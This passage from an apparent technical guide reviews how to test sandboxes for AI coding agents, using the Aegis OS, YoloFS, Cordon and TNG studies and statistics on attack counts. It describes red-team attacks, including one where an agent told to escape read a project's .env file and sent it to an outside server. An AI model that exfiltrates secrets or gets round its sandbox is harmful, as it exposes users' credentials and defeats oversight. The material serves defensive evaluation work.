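*Aegis OS* applies this method to eight components, rerunning 80 attacks each time. Without the operating system's sandbox, all 30 attacks in three categories succeeded. Removing any one of six other components let through all ten attacks in one category. The last component separates organizations that share the system, and removing it let through only five of ten attacks because the file store had its own check. The paper notes that this pattern is partly by design, since each category was meant to exercise one component, but the results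 still show that the attacks work when nothing stops them.

### Ordinary work

The builder should next run the project's normal jobs inside and outside the sandbox, because users may switch off a sandbox that gets in the way of their work.

| Job | Expected result inside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Build | Finishes with the same warnings and errors as outside |
| Test suite | The same tests pass and fail, over several runs |
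| Package installation | Finishes, and the proxy's log lists only the package registry |
| Short commands | The added time is small enough to ignore over a whole session |

For the last row, the builder can time `true`, a program that does nothing, then `git status` and the test suite. Wang and Zheng took the median of 20 runs after a warm-up, which is a reasonable method to copy. The measurement should include everything the user waits for, such as listing the changes and saving a snapshot, not just the start-up time that sandbox developers usually report. An extra 50 milliseconds per command adds 10 seconds to a 200-command session.

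The 112 routine tasks in the YoloFS study offer a model for a larger test. Zhong and colleagues created them by combining 18 file operations with different locations. A program typed each request into the agent's normal terminal interface. When the agent finished, or after three minutes, a checker compared the files' contents and permissions with the expected result.

Claude Code with YoloFS completed 99% of tasks, with an average of 0.4 user interactions per task. It completed every task inside the project without a prompt, and every task outside it with an average of 0.9 prompts. The only failures were on tasks involving symbolic links, of which it completed 95%. Claude Code without YoloFS had the same success rate on those tasks, so the new file system probably did not cause the failures. Each task was a single operation, so the results are easy to interpret but are weak evidence of how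 the sandbox would perform over an hour of mixed work. A builder could instead test the sandbox on ten recent changes from the project's own history.

Chen and colleagues compared agents with and without Cordon on parts of two public benchmarks. On τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers, the success rate was 87.5% without Cordon and 90% with it, a difference they attribute to chance. On Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, the success rate was 100% with and without Cordon. These tasks were probably too easy to show whether Cordon moderately impairs an agent.

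### Testing with a live agent

Scripts can test the sandbox's rules, but only a live agent can show whether a report of changed files leads to a better decision. In the 11 YoloFS tasks described earlier, where a routine command also did hidden damage, the researchers hid the cause at four depths:

| Where the damage was hidden | Tasks | Reversed by the agent | Left for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
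| One readable script | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A script called by a Makefile | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A chain of three or more steps | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A compiled program without source code | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The depth made no visible difference, which makes sense because the agent was reacting to the list of changes and didn't need to understand the program first. But each group had only two or three tasks, so a moderate effect could easily have been missed.

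Copilot and Gemini did much worse. Copilot let the damage happen in ten tasks, the same number as Claude Code without YoloFS. Gemini let it happen in nine and failed to run the command in the other two.

The agent reversed eight of the 11 accidents, but if those tasks were a random sample of such accidents, the true share it would reverse could be anywhere from about 39% to 94%. The gap between Claude Code with YoloFS and without it is too large to be luck, but it comes from projects of at most 41 lines. The agents also used models that newer ones have since replaced, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. A newer model might notice more damage, or it might find more ways around a restriction.

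The original files stayed intact in all 11 tasks. This result depends much less on the model, because YoloFS holds back every change whether or not the agent notices a problem. In the three remaining tasks, a user would still have had to reject the changes.

TNG Technology Consulting used a live agent differently, telling it to attack. The company planted dummy keys in a project's `.env` and more secrets outside the project, gave the agent a file of instructions for escaping, and turned off the approval prompts. It tried four sandboxes:

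- Claude Code's sandbox on macOS blocked writes outside the project, but the agent read `.env` and sent all of it to an outside server.
- nono could not block a single file inside a permitted directory on Linux, and restricting the network took careful configuration.
- TNG's own wrapper, OMAC, blocked `.env` and access outside the project, and sent network traffic through a proxy.
- TNG's container hid `.env` and restricted the network. The agent could still wipe the container's own files, but the host was unharmed.

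TNG built two of the four sandboxes, and those two did best. It also published no counts or configuration files. The Claude Code result is surprising because Anthropic says the sandbox's proxy starts with no domains allowed. Turning off the approval prompts may have let the connection through, but TNG doesn't say. A builder should test the exact settings users will have, including any mode that skips approvals.

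### Comparing a sandbox with other defenses

The two largest attack tests compare a new system with existing kinds of protection. *Aegis OS* reports 80 attacks, ten in each of eight categories. All 80 succeeded on an unprotected machine, as the paper intended. The table shows how many succeeded against Aegis OS and against a sandbox that, like those of Claude Code and Codex, lets the agent write to the live project:

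| Category | Live-project sandbox with network | Same sandbox without network | Aegis OS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging files | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Reading credentials | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Sending secrets out | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaching another organization's data | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Planting files that run later | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Misusing a credential or an allowed site | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Applying half of a conflicting change | 10 | 10 | 0 |
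| Overwriting another agent's edit | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | **68** | **48** | **0** |

The totals make the older design look worse than it is for one developer. The live-project sandbox was a reconstruction of the general design, not either company's product. In the main test, the first category's attacks wrote to files outside the workspace, but for the live-project sandbox the paper instead counts destructive commands inside the project, which that design deliberately allows. The sandbox also had no way to separate organizations or merge edits, so it was bound to fail three more categories. When it ran without network access, only 8 of its 48 failures came from the four categories where it had a relevant defense.

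Thirty of those 40 other failures happened because the agent was working on the live files, which is the problem a working copy solves. But a reader could have predicted them from the two designs without running any attacks.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, which combine nine kinds of existing defense with five kinds of harm:

- writing to a sensitive file directly
- writing to one through a command
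- putting a secret in an outgoing message
- using a command to send out data derived from a secret
- deleting a large number of files

An unprotected agent caused the harm in all 45 cases. The existing defenses stopped it in 14, missed it in 26 and detected it only afterwards in 5, while Cordon stopped it in all 45.

The figure of 14 comes from small programs that the researchers wrote to imitate each kind of defense, not from real products, and each workflow ran against only one of them. A developer who combines a sandbox, a command filter and a scan of outgoing messages might stop more. One of the nine kinds only reviews logs after the event, so it could not have prevented anything, and it probably accounts for the five late detections. Cordon's own developers chose the five kinds of harm it had to detect. The result supports their argument that some harm becomes visible only when a system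 considers several steps together, but it is not a reliable estimate of how much harm Cordon would stop in normal use.

### What no successes in 80 attacks can prove

Suppose each attack has the same chance *p* of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that 80 attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)^80. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.7%, so a system that lets through one attack in 27 would still have a 5% chance of a perfect score. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of trials, which gives 3.75% here. The same calculation for other numbers of trials gives these limits:

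| Independent trials, all blocked | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 45 | 6.4% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The 80 attacks on Aegis OS were not independent. Within a category, they mostly repeat one idea with a different file or address, and tests with components switched off show that a given component usually stops all ten attacks in a category or none of them. The last two categories use the same ten conflicting changes, one to check whether half of a change was applied and the other to check whether another agent's edit was lost. The evidence is therefore closer to eight trials than to 80, and eight trials can't rule out an attack success rate of 31%. Cordon's 45 workflows have a similar problem, because they repeat five kinds of harm.

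Even 300 independent trials would measure protection only against attacks like the ones in the sample. The developers chose these attacks knowing what their systems could block, while a real attacker looks for something they didn't consider and can keep trying. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed is 63%. *Aegis OS* states that its attacks show each mechanism working as specified but don't rule out a bypass nobody modeled.

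A builder learns more from varied tests than from repeated ones. The kernel allows or refuses a write to a given path consistently from run to run, so one attempt per configuration is enough, and the time is better spent testing another path, kind of link or program. Repetition helps when results depend on timing, as with background processes and edits during a session, or on a model's decisions. Someone who didn't build the sandbox should write some of the tests.

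The whole list should run again after every change to the kernel, the harness or the sandbox's settings. The mount error in Aegis OS affected only Linux, so tests on macOS could not have found it.
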